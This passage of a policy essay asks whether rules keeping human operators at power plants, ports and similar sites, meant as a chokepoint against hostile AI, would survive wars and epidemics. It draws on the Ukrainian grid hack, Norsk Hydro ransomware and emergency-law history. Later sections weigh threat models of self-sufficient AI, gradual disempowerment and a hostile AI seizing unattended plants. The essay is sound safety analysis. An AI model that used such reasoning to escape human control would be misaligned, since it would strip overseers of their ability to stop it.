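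### Living at the control room

Organizations that run electricity grids faced the same virus but could not wait two years for new technology. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which balances the state's power supply and demand minute by minute, isolated its operators instead. On March 23, 2020, 37 volunteers moved into trailers at its two control centers and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). Thirty-one were grid operators, and the others handled management, cooking and building upkeep. One center worked days and the other nights. Families could visit on Thursdays but had to stay outside the gate.

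NYISO, New York's grid operator, planned to have staff from two local utilities help run the grid if the virus reached both its control rooms at once, according to *We Have Never Done This Before* (Northey and Iaconangelo, 2020). California's grid operator also isolated its critical staff, and PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, moved to 12-hour shifts and prepared to house workers, according to Power Magazine. In NYISO's *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*, its head of operations compared a grid without operators to a plane without pilots.

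This counts only slightly against the simple prediction. Trailers and meals for 37 people cost very little compared with a blackout, and isolation worked well enough to prevent a severe shortage. If the operators had been ill for a year or been drafted, trailers would not have solved the problem, and NYISO would have had both the time and a strong reason to automate more of the work.

When a job takes a long time to learn and no approved machine can do it, the fastest option is usually to protect or overwork the people who already know it. That is why keeping scarce operators in place made sense, and why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its minimum crew sizes for reactors that spring.

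### Restoring Ukraine's grid by hand

On December 23, 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian power distribution companies left up to 225,000 customers without electricity for several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) from E-ISAC, the American power industry's center for sharing security information. Dispatchers could no longer see or control their networks, and the attackers had wrecked some of the digital equipment the dispatchers needed to restart the system remotely.

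Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers. It reported an intrusion starting at 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected everyone by 6:56 p.m.

Old equipment helped crews restore power. The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reported in 2016, and the crews knew where to go and what to do. SANS warned that utilities relying more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. The dispatchers' screens took much longer to restore than the power. More than two months later, the affected sites were still operating under constraints, according to NDTV's *Sophisticated Attackers Hacked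 Ukrainian Electric Grid*.

The attack had mostly left breakers open without destroying them, which a person can undo in minutes. Manual controls are much less useful when the equipment is destroyed. Since 2022 Russia has bombed Ukraine's large transformers, which are hard to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* reports that some observers still credit skilled use of manual controls with helping the grid withstand cyberattacks during the war.

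The 2015 attack started an argument in the United States about whether to keep or restore manual controls. Michael Assante of the SANS Institute and two colleagues had already proposed putting more people and nonprogrammable backups at the most important points on the grid. One of the three recalled a man called Fred, who used to sleep at a substation and change settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, called the return to manual operation "a step backward" and wanted utilities to focus on better software. Utilities can combine the two approaches. Better software does not help much when it fails, but keeping operators like Fred means paying them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

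Marty Edwards, who led the federal team for industrial cyber emergencies, told E&E News that distance was a further problem. If 30 substations each need a one-hour visit, including the drive, ten crews can finish in three hours. A more automated utility with two crews would need 15 hours, or 45 if its substations were spread across several states and each visit took three hours.

### Norsk Hydro without its computers

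Early on March 19, 2019, ransomware locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company shut down its network and refused to pay the ransom. For six to eight weeks, most of its operations had to work as if they had no computers or phones, company spokesman Halvor Molland says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. The attack cost about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time.

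Four of Hydro's five business areas produced close to normal amounts using "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures", according to the company. The fifth, which presses aluminum into parts for other manufacturers, was affected most. Many of its machines could still run because they were not directly connected to the company's office network, but the staff had lost the customer lists and order books that showed what to make.

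Paper therefore mattered as much as hand controls. At a tube plant in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computers had printed all the orders, and the plant carried on almost as normal. A German plant had a printed list of its 16,000 spare parts. Technical staff in Britain drew plans with pencils and rulers, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Elsewhere, workers searched wastepaper baskets for customer details.

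Retired employees also came back. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* reports that they knew the old paper system. Molland says they also knew how to run some machines by hand, which nobody still employed there had done. He thinks the newspapers exaggerated in saying that pensioners had saved the company, but he concluded that Hydro had automated some factories too much and removed "a few too many buttons".

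Hydro's power stations escaped the 2019 attack because Norwegian emergency rules required them to keep their systems separate from the company's office network. Like a human-operation mandate, that requirement imposed a burden in ordinary years to protect against a rare failure, but it did not depend on anyone's skill or on pensioners who were still well enough to help.

In both Ukraine and Norway, a control-system failure made people more valuable for a time, but it did not make the companies want to work by hand permanently. Hydro spent the weeks of manual work rebuilding its computers, and its Danish plants bought a new server and 25 PCs and wrote a new shop-floor system before the emergency ended.

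### Jamming, danger and occupation

Drones in Ukraine show that a control failure can also favor automation. A pilot steers a drone by radio from several kilometers away, and the enemy can jam the signal. Since nobody can climb aboard to take over, the army can connect the pilot by a long optical cable or let software on the drone navigate through the jamming and complete the last part of the flight. Jamming pushes toward autonomy because it cuts off the pilot. In the attack on Ukraine's grid, the computer was cut off instead, and people could still drive to the breakers.

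Danger and a shortage of soldiers both favor automation. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, according to an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Many frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of the troops they should have. The defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move drone pilots off the battlefield and eventually make drones fully autonomous. In late 2025, armed ground robots reportedly held frontline positions for 45 days.

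People still steered those robots from safer places and reloaded them every 48 hours. Full autonomy remains rare, according to The Cipher Brief, and operators still control or supervise most systems. In the war with Iran, too, both sides have used thousands of cheap, partly autonomous attack drones. An army accepts losing a drone to a software error far more readily than a utility would accept losing a transformer, so software good enough for a $400 drone may be far from good enough for a power grid.

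Emergencies sometimes require people to work in dangerous places. At Chernobyl, soldiers cleared the roof after the robots failed. At Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear plant, Ukrainian staff kept working after Russian troops seized it in March 2022, even as shelling repeatedly threatened the site and its power lines. The last of its six reactors stopped supplying electricity that September, but even a shut-down plant needs a crew. Many employees eventually left, and the Russian managers brought in others.

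The occupiers of the Zaporizhzhia plant needed its Ukrainian operators, but this gave the operators little power over them. Soldiers controlled the plant, and most of the staff lived in the town next to it, so a walkout that led to an accident would have endangered their own families first. A human chokepoint requires people to be physically present, and the staff were, but they were hardly free to refuse to work.

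Ukraine's draft reservations have also shifted some of the shortage of people from power companies to the army. Power companies that keep their staff have less need to automate, while the army has had to look for robots.

### What manual control needs

A company that wants people to take over from failed machines needs controls that work without the main computers, enough staff nearby who know how to use them, and reliable information. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026), prompted by the power cut in Venezuela that January, describes how false readings can hide problems from operators. At Iran's enrichment plants in 2009, the instruments showed normal operation while centrifuges were tearing themselves apart. An operator with a working hand switch will not use it if every screen shows normal readings. He needs a gauge that does not depend on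 the same computers, or a colleague who can go and look at the equipment.

Each of these becomes harder to keep once automation is routine. If a plant stops running its machines by hand and replaces 8 percent of its operators every year, then after ten years 43 percent of its operators will have run the machines by hand. After 20 years, 19 percent will have, and they will be two decades out of practice. The plant may look as well staffed as before. For some machines at Hydro, no operators were left who had run them by hand, and the company discovered this only when it needed those operators.

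Regular practice can slow the loss of manual skills. A plant could run by hand for one shift a month, which would train new operators and reveal missing buttons before an emergency did. But the plant would probably produce less on those shifts and might make more mistakes, so a manager under pressure to meet targets has a reason to cancel them. Written instructions cost less and help with simple jobs such as closing a breaker, but they are a poor substitute for practice when an operator has to judge by sound or feel whether a machine is running properly.

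A company that automates to get through a worker shortage may therefore find it harder to cope when its computers fail. Robot patents in the Chinese counties stayed high after the migrants could travel again. If factories there install the machines and stop hiring people for the work, they will be safer from the next lockdown but have fewer people who can take over by hand after a cyberattack.

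## Whether suspended rules come back

Many of the rules that governments suspended were fairly easy to restore. American states went back to their ordinary limits on women's hours soon after the Second World War, and the usual driving limits applied to all truckers again in October 2022. Other suspensions led to lasting changes, such as Japan's standing 250 mSv limit for serious nuclear emergencies. Restoring human operation of a factory would be harder, because a rule change alone will not bring back the workers who could run it by hand.

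### The ratchet thesis

The best-known theory of the lasting effects of emergencies comes from Robert Higgs, an American economic historian. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that government power rises steeply in a crisis and falls only part of the way back afterward, so it starts the next crisis at a higher level. He called this a ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. According to the Independent Institute, where he is a senior fellow, Higgs used it to explain how a federal government designed to have few powers became so large in the twentieth century.

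In a crisis, people want the government to act, so it takes new powers and sets up offices to use them. When the crisis passes, those offices have staff and budgets to defend, and the people who gained from them want to keep their gains. Voters have also got used to measures they would once have thought improper. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, stresses that in Higgs's account a crisis enlarges the government only when the prevailing ideology accepts it. In the depression of the 1890s, for example, most American leaders thought the government should stay out of the economy, and the government's powers hardly grew.

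Higgs's thesis is hard to test. Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national income before a war, 30 percent during it and 15 percent afterward. The war seems to have added five points. But if spending would have reached 13 percent anyway, as voters grew richer and wanted pensions, the war added only two. The result also depends on how government growth is measured. An Independent Institute introduction to a symposium on Higgs's work reports that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled, so federal employees per 1,000 Americans fell from about 13 to 9. Higgs could reply that he cares more about what the government is allowed to do than about how many people it employs, but the scope of its powers is harder to measure.

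Critics also object that Higgs treats government as intruding on an economy that would otherwise run without it, when the law always determines what employers and workers may do to each other. This objection matters for labor rules because lifting an hours limit reduces what the state requires of employers, and restoring the limit uses state power, as restoring British craft customs did in 1919.

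The thesis therefore predicts most directly that governments will keep the power to suspend rules. Some evidence supports this. Congress revived the power to waive ship-crew rules in 1950, three years after the wartime version ran out, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed making its pandemic work-hour limits a permanent option. Whether the rule itself returns is a separate question, and Higgs's mechanism is more useful for answering it than his conclusion, because the mechanism concerns who has got used to the relaxed rule and who would lose if the old one came back.

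### Expiry dates and votes

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was under four national emergencies, the oldest declared in 1933. None had an end date, and members of Congress had apparently paid little attention to most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*. The committee identified 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

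Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, describes the act's three main safeguards. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, Congress can vote to end it sooner, and Congress must consider every six months whether to do so.

Renewing an emergency takes only a short notice. In March 2026 President Trump told Congress that the emergency he had declared for his global tariffs would continue for another year, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs the month before. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* notes that every president since George W. Bush has extended the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

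The expiry rule has ended very few emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Presidents ended 22 by order, sometimes because a newer emergency had replaced them, and nine were still in force in June 2026. One, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. Only one expired on its anniversary, and by then a newer emergency protected the same property. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

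The number of national emergencies in force grew from 30 in February 2019, according to *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019), to 48 in 2025, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The Fulcrum puts the total above 50.

Votes in Congress have rarely ended emergencies either. The 1976 Act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of provision unconstitutional. A president can now veto the resolution, as Trump did twice after Congress voted to end his 2019 border emergency. POGO counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, which President Biden had already planned to end a month later.

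Congress has almost never held the six-monthly votes. In 2025 the House changed its rules to avoid voting on the tariff emergencies, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*. In February 2026 the House voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada (U.S. House of Representatives' *H. J. Res. 72* (2026)), but such a resolution also needs Senate approval and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

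These figures understate how well expiry dates work for labor rules. Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, so few Americans lose anything when the president renews them. The pandemic relief for truckers ended after the industry's own association turned against it. An expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to object, but officials can still renew the measure. The energy secretary has renewed his 90-day order for Michigan's Campbell coal plant six times over the state's objections.

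An expiry date is stronger when someone other than the official using the power has to approve the renewal. The *Article One Act* (2026), a June bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would end national emergencies unless Congress approved them. A House committee unanimously passed an earlier version, which gave Congress 30 days to approve an emergency, in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, thinks reform is unlikely while Trump is president because he would almost certainly veto it.

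### Britain's second restoration pledge

In the Second World War, British unions again gave up customs about who could do skilled work, and Parliament again promised to restore them. The Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1942 required employers to bring the customs back within two months of the end of the war and keep them for 18 months, compared with 12 months in 1919. Unions and employers could agree in writing to waive these requirements. One employer, the MP Austin Hopkinson, told the Commons that he would defy the law if necessary, according to Hansard's *Clause 5 offences and penalties*.

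He did not have to during at least the Act's first eight years, because the "end of the war" meant a date chosen by the minister of labour, and no minister chose one. In 1947 a council of employers and unions recommended another year's delay to avoid disturbing production, and the government agreed (Hansard's *Trade Practices* (1947)). Emergency legislation moved the deadline every year, so the war had still not legally ended in 1950.

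Because the war period kept growing, the duty to restore also came to cover changes that employers had made in peacetime. To fix this, the minister, George Isaacs, introduced a bill in November 1950 that limited the duty to changes made before August 15, 1945, and removed the deadline. Restoration would begin only if a minister recommended it and an order followed. Isaacs said there was "absolutely no desire or intention on either side to go back" (Hansard (1950)). Malcolm McCorquodale, speaking for the opposition, welcomed putting the old customs into "cold storage" and hoped they would stay there until they passed into oblivion.

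The bill became law that December. Hansard's index page *Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act* lists no later debate on it, which suggests that no government ever ordered the customs restored, although an order that nobody challenged might have left no debate.

After 1945 the unions had a stronger legal claim than in 1919 but little reason to use it. They had wanted the customs mainly as protection against unemployment, which was now very low. Many less skilled workers had also joined the unions, so the unions would have had to push out their own members to restore the old rule. Women were still doing jobs in engineering and on buses that custom had once reserved for men.

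Records also mattered less. Employers and unions were supposed to register each change at a local labor office, but Isaacs said they had made a huge number of agreements among themselves and reported very few. He took this as a sign of good relations. Another Labour MP, who had been through the strikes over restoration after the First World War, expected trouble if unemployment returned and the two sides had to work out what the prewar practice had been.

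The unions themselves supported the delay and the new law, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. One Labour MP thought the bill proved that Parliament would keep its word. The Act worked more as a safeguard that the unions could have tried to invoke if mass unemployment had returned. They could not invoke it on their own, because the 1950 law left the decision to ministers.

### Pandemic waivers that lasted

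Before 2020, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, generally paid for video appointments only if the patient was at a rural clinic or similar site. The government waived this rule in March 2020 so that patients could see a doctor from home. That November, it also let hospitals treat some seriously ill patients at home by waiving the rule that nurses must be on the premises around the clock. In place of that rule, a nurse or paramedic had to visit each patient at least twice a day.

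Congress has kept extending the telehealth and hospital-at-home waivers. It extended the hospital-at-home waiver for two years in 2022, but for only 90 days in 2024 (American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet*, 2024). Both waivers lapsed again for a few days in early 2026, during a partial government shutdown, until Congress reinstated them (TechTarget's *Telehealth, hospital-at-home waivers get years-long extensions*).

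The law signed on February 3, 2026, temporarily extended the telehealth waivers to December 31, 2027, and hospital care at home to September 30, 2030, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Consolidated Appropriations Act 2026 Section by Section*. By the end of 2027, the telehealth waivers, introduced for the pandemic, will have lasted nearly eight years. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health points out in *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* that the stricter telehealth policy from before the pandemic is still the permanent one.

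The waivers lasted mainly because people liked them and the results looked good. *Lawmakers extend CMS hospital-at-home waiver for five years* (Henry, 2026) describes the home program as safe and popular, with lower costs after patients leave care. Henry wrote it for the American Medical Association, which had lobbied for the extension. Hospitals also choose which patients to treat at home, and those patients may have been more likely to do well anyway. The 2026 law requires another study, which should give better evidence if it compares similar patients.

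Doctors, hospitals and patients all gained from these waivers and could say so each time the deadline approached. California's higher limits on patients per nurse had no such broad support, and the state soon ended them. Most of Medicare's other pandemic waivers ended in 2023, so the two that survived are not typical, but they show how an emergency can serve as a trial. If the trial goes well, it rightly weakens the case for the old rule. The danger is that officials may relax a rule permanently without having measured the effects of suspending it, as the NRC's proposal on work hours would do.

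### Bringing back a crew

The discussion so far concerns *legal reversibility*, meaning whether the rule binds again. *Practical reversibility* is whether anyone can comply with it. For a limit on working hours, the two are nearly the same. If the limit returns at midnight, the employer can send people home earlier the next day, though this may reduce output or require hiring. The workers, machines and skills are still there.

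A minimum-crew rule is harder to restore if the owner has used the suspension to run without a crew. Suppose a nuclear plant got permission to run automatically, then dismissed its operators, removed the manual controls and closed its training department. When the permission ended, it would need 13 operators to keep four on duty around the clock within the normal limits on working hours.

It cannot simply call the old ones back. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, an operator's licence expires when he leaves the company. A replacement has to go through roughly these steps, with the times only illustrative:

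1. The plant recruits people who already have power plant experience, which takes about four months.
2. They spend six months in class learning how this plant's systems work.
3. They train for ten months on a simulator that matches the control room, and on shift, where a licensed operator has to supervise them whenever they touch the controls.
4. They pass a medical examination, a written exam and an operating test, which takes another two months.

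That comes to 22 months. If one trainee in five drops out or fails, the plant must start with 17 people to end up with 13. If the plant has no licence holders left, nobody can supervise the trainees on shift. New plants have the same problem and rely on simulators until their first crew qualifies, but an owner who has scrapped the controls has probably scrapped the simulator too. If replacing both takes 18 months, and recruitment and classes go on in the meantime, the total is about 30 months.

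How long the return takes depends almost entirely on what the owner kept:

| What is left when the rule returns | What the plant must do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators still working normal shifts | Change the schedule | A day |
| Operators employed and licensed, but out of practice | Have each work 40 hours under a licensed operator | A week or two |
| Operators who left within the past two years | Rehire and retrain them; the NRC may waive their exams | A few months |
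| Controls and simulator, but no operators | Recruit, train and test a new crew | About 22 months |
| None of these | Rebuild the controls and simulator as well | About 30 months |

A six-month suspension could therefore take five times as long to undo. During that time the regulator would have to shut the plant or let it keep running without the crew. If the area needs the electricity, the regulator will probably extend the permission and may extend it again the next year, much as British ministers kept postponing the official end of the war. By then the owner would also have invested in the new arrangement and, if nothing had gone wrong, would have a good record to point to.

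A regulator can prevent much of this by attaching conditions to the suspension. It could require the owner to leave the controls in place, keep the simulator running and give a full set of operators enough shifts to stay in practice. A plant with half its operators ill could still use such a waiver, because the sick operators would return, but it would be of almost no use to an owner who wanted to save on wages.

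## The argument that human-operation rules would fall in a crisis

The argument that a human-operation mandate would not last through a war or an epidemic has four premises:

1. In a serious crisis, governments set aside rules that slow output.
2. They would treat a rule requiring people on site as one of these.
3. Machines able to run the site would be at hand.
4. Once people had left, nobody would put them back in time.

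The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 81 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion.

The historical studies do not test the argument directly, because none covers a rule that kept people at a site machines could already run. Supporters of keeping people on site have offered reasons and forecasts but no tests. Oregon and New Jersey offer a closer comparison. Both long required attendants to pump gasoline, although drivers in other states pumped their own. In March 2020 Oregon let drivers serve themselves at stations that were short of attendants, and in 2023 it ended its general ban on self-service. New Jersey kept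 its ban through the pandemic. The comparison is limited because the stakes were low in both states and because customers, not machines, took the attendants' place in Oregon.

### Proposals to keep people on site

In May 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee proposed keeping people firmly in control of the physical world, an approach he called *physicalism*, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He argued that a hostile AI would start out with no power plants, factories or workers, and that the internet would soon fail without the people who repair it. Drawing on a cybersecurity expert, he suggested measures that included putting safety-critical systems on separate networks, run by workers on site.

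Some proposals would ban AI from infrastructure instead of requiring human operators. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) suggests banning AI from power generation, gas lines and water treatment. A personal essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, would also ban it from aircraft, vehicles, ships and robot bodies. Such bans would not create human chokepoints, because an owner could legally run an unattended plant on older automation that contains no AI, and a hostile AI might break into its controls.

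There is also a political reason to keep people necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that wants educated workers has to build schools, and it may have to extend the vote to get willing soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their people and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work and its profits paid most of the taxes, governments everywhere could end up in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check.

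A human-operation mandate would preserve little of this influence. Power plants and ports employ a small part of the population, so most citizens would still lose their importance as workers and taxpayers. The people who kept their jobs could bargain hard, as the South Wales miners did in 1915, but they might bargain mainly for themselves.

### Rules that fell and rules that held

Governments have suspended many rules that slowed output, from British craft customs to American limits on truckers' hours. Suspensions are easier to find in the historical record than rules that stayed in force, because a suspension produces an order, a debate and sometimes a lawsuit. A count of known suspensions therefore doesn't show how often such rules are suspended. If a government suspended 30 of them in a war, that would be most of them if it had 40, but only 5% if it had 600.

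Governments have kept some rules in force during crises, so a list of only the suspensions makes them look more ruthless than they are. The United States kept its federal minimum ages for factory and hazardous work during the Second World War. In 2020 airliners still flew with two pilots, truckers still needed licenses and drug tests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its minimum crew requirements.

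Most of the rules that held, though, were easy to keep or guarded against an accident people could readily picture. Employers could hire women instead of children, and the NRC never had to choose between enforcing its crew rule and keeping the power on. The argument can still be right if most rules survive, as long as the ones that become hard to keep in a particular crisis fall.

A human-operation mandate could become very expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value is lost to a limit on AI, the harder companies will work to get around it, so they see such limits mostly as stopgaps. The mandate's benefit would be hard to show to a minister facing blackouts, because the disaster it guards against has never happened. The benefit would be easier to show if an AI system had already caused serious harm somewhere, and officials might then defend the mandate as firmly as they defend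 reactor crews.

Officials tend to want exceptions even to rules written to keep people in charge of machines. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as issued in 2023, let the deputy secretary waive its required reviews by senior officials when the military need was urgent.

### Whether officials would see people as the obstacle

Most of the suspensions got more work out of people. Munitions workers came in on Sundays, and nurses took on a third patient. Since these measures kept people on site or brought more of them in, they are weak evidence of whether a government would send workers home. An official short of operators would probably start by lengthening shifts, recalling retirees and housing staff in trailers beside the control room, all of which a human-operation mandate allows.

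Dilution is the closest to replacement, because it let a factory run with far fewer skilled men. But the factory still employed many people, and it stopped if the men who set the tools walked out.

Defenders of the argument can reply that ministers in 1915 sent in more people because they had nothing else to send. Once women had shown they could make shells, the ministry required some contractors to employ a quota of them. A government that trusted machines could write a similar quota for machine-run shifts into its contracts and conscript the operators.

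Suspending the mandate would be more tempting the more workers it requires. At about 13 operators per reactor, the roughly 95 reactors in the United States would need about 1,200 people, or somewhat more in practice. A country at war can spare that many, since Ukraine has exempted around a million workers from the draft. Ports and chip factories employ many more people, so a shortage of soldiers would create more pressure to suspend the mandate there.

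The output lost to a human-operation rule could matter more than the number of workers it requires. Suppose an automated port could unload a ship in 20 hours and one with dockworkers takes 30. In a war, the extra ten hours would concern the navy long before the dockworkers' wages concerned anyone. A lighter rule could let machines do the unloading and require only a few people to be present, which would add almost no delay or expense. But if the port could keep running after those people left, they would not be a human chokepoint. The rule lets people stop a site only to the extent that the site depends on them, and that dependence also makes the rule a burden when workers are scarce.

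### Whether machines could take over

History is least helpful on this premise because no government in the earlier crises had a machine that could run a munitions works, a coal mine or a reactor without people. At Chernobyl, the robots broke down and soldiers went onto the roof. The record therefore cannot show whether ministers kept people in place because they valued them or because they had no choice.

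The closest thing to evidence is therefore a disagreement about the future. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to keep the power plants running, mine quartz, make it into chips and repair one another. She wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

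Lee thinks this is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 percent. His median forecast was 50 years.

They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the main limit is their brains rather than their bodies, as with self-driving cars, and expects the brains to improve quickly. Lee emphasizes the body. He points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and that a human body heals after a cut and works for decades, while a prototype robot may need a repair after a few days. He adds that technologies that seem ready can spread slowly for mundane reasons. Six years after he saw a sidewalk delivery robot working well on a university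 campus, its maker had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere.

Lee also doubted that AI systems would have all the knowledge they needed. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error.

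Robot makers are at least producing many more robots. Humanoid shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Yu (2026) in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites a similar estimate for the quarter, 16,500, up 347 percent from a year earlier. Lee had said that a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

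But most of the third quarter's growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, which are a poor test of whether a robot could maintain a power plant. Blake's *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (2026) reports that robot hands still regularly fail at tasks that require adjusting to an object, and that batteries last two to four hours. A robot on a 12-hour shift would have to recharge or swap its battery several times. Robots' legs have improved faster. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, while the best robot in 2025 took more than two and a half hours. According to the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), the 2026 robot ran on a pre-mapped track in its own lane, followed by a human support crew.

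Robot control software also performs unevenly. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of AI in machines, report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, but that a newer model performed impressively in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it.

But a crisis government could manage without self-sufficient AI, because it would only need one site to run for the length of the emergency, while people elsewhere made the spare parts and repaired the robots. Control-desk work would probably be the easiest to hand over to AI, since it isn't physical if motors already move the valves. Repairs would be the hardest. Lee himself expects specialized machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest.

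Whether the plant would still be a human chokepoint depends on how often it needed the remaining human work. Suppose faults that only people can fix occur at random, once every ten days on average, and each one stops the plant. After a walkout, the plant would have about a 5 percent chance of running for a month. If better machines cut these faults to one every 100 days, the chance would rise to about 74 percent. So a plant could stop being a chokepoint while people still did essential work there.

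A mandate would be a better safeguard if it kept many skilled people in place, under different employers. Cotra and Lee discussed a halfway stage in which AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Such workers could still walk out, but AI could replace them with almost anybody. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She worries that once it takes only thousands, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to sustain it.

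If Lee is right, AI will depend on people for decades even without a mandate. The mandate would matter soon if Cotra is right, but she doubts that regulation would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She reasons that the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate, which is true of chip design but much less true of nuclear power, where the NRC can refuse a license. She also accepts that deployment matters, since AI systems capable of building and maintaining power plants might struggle to take over quickly if people were still doing that work, though the systems might find an unexpected solution.

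### Whether people would come back

This premise depends on whether a suspension can be reversed in practice, but the record of restored rules mostly concerns whether it can be reversed in law. A regulator could reinstate a crew rule long before an owner who had scrapped the controls could comply with it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access needed to switch an AI system off, but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no other way to provide the service. Alt and colleagues add that owners redesign a site around its machines, as has already happened in warehouses and ports, and that workers lose the practical understanding needed to run it. They compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change.

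Skills may decline even before the workers leave. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies and workers have less reason to invest in training for a job they expect machines to take. Few 20-year-olds would start a long apprenticeship in a trade that the next emergency might abolish. If everyone expected a human-operation mandate to be suspended, there could be too few qualified people to comply with it, which would itself be a reason to suspend it.

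However, most crises are too short for owners to replace a crew with machines. Few German firms bought advanced production equipment during the pandemic, and operators who are off sick can return when they recover. If the machines are not already installed, a six-month suspension may end before the owner has finished ordering them. Operators are hard to bring back mainly when the machines were already in place or the crisis was long. The last two premises are therefore closely connected, because what an owner is allowed to install in peacetime largely determines how much a suspension could change.

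It also matters how long "in time" is. For an ordinary labor rule, it is enough that the workers eventually return, but a safeguard against misaligned AI has to be working when it is needed. If most of a country's power plants ran without people for a year, a hostile AI would have that year to act, even if every operator returned afterward.

### Why a war might keep people on site

A war also gives governments a reason to want people at the controls. An enemy will try to break into power systems, and networked automation gives it more to attack. Military commanders who remember the cyberattacks behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout or on Norsk Hydro might oppose removing operators even more strongly than unions would.

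The mandate would then have support from people who never think about misaligned AI. Understanding AI makes this point about separate networks with on-site workers, which are worth having as protection against terrorists and foreign governments even if AI never turns hostile. An enemy could also use AI to find weaknesses in the defender's software much faster than human hackers could. The more a government feared this, the less it would want to entrust its whole grid to software during a war. It could keep the operators by exempting them from the draft, as Ukraine has.

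This is a good objection to the claim that officials would see people as an obstacle. When a control system fails, the crew keeps the site running, so suspending the human-operation rules would be senseless. But the objection depends on the crew being able to work without the computers. It is also weaker in a long labor shortage, such as one caused by an epidemic that kills many operators, and a major war could easily bring both kinds of crisis at once. People are also vulnerable to bombs, so an army may prefer machines at the sites nearest the front and people everywhere else.

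### When the rule ought to give way

Some would say that the mandate should not always survive a crisis. Suppose an epidemic has put most of a plant's operators in hospital during a severe cold spell. An automatic system could keep the plant running. If the law required a full crew, the plant would shut down, and people might freeze in their homes because of a rule meant to guard against a danger that nobody could see.

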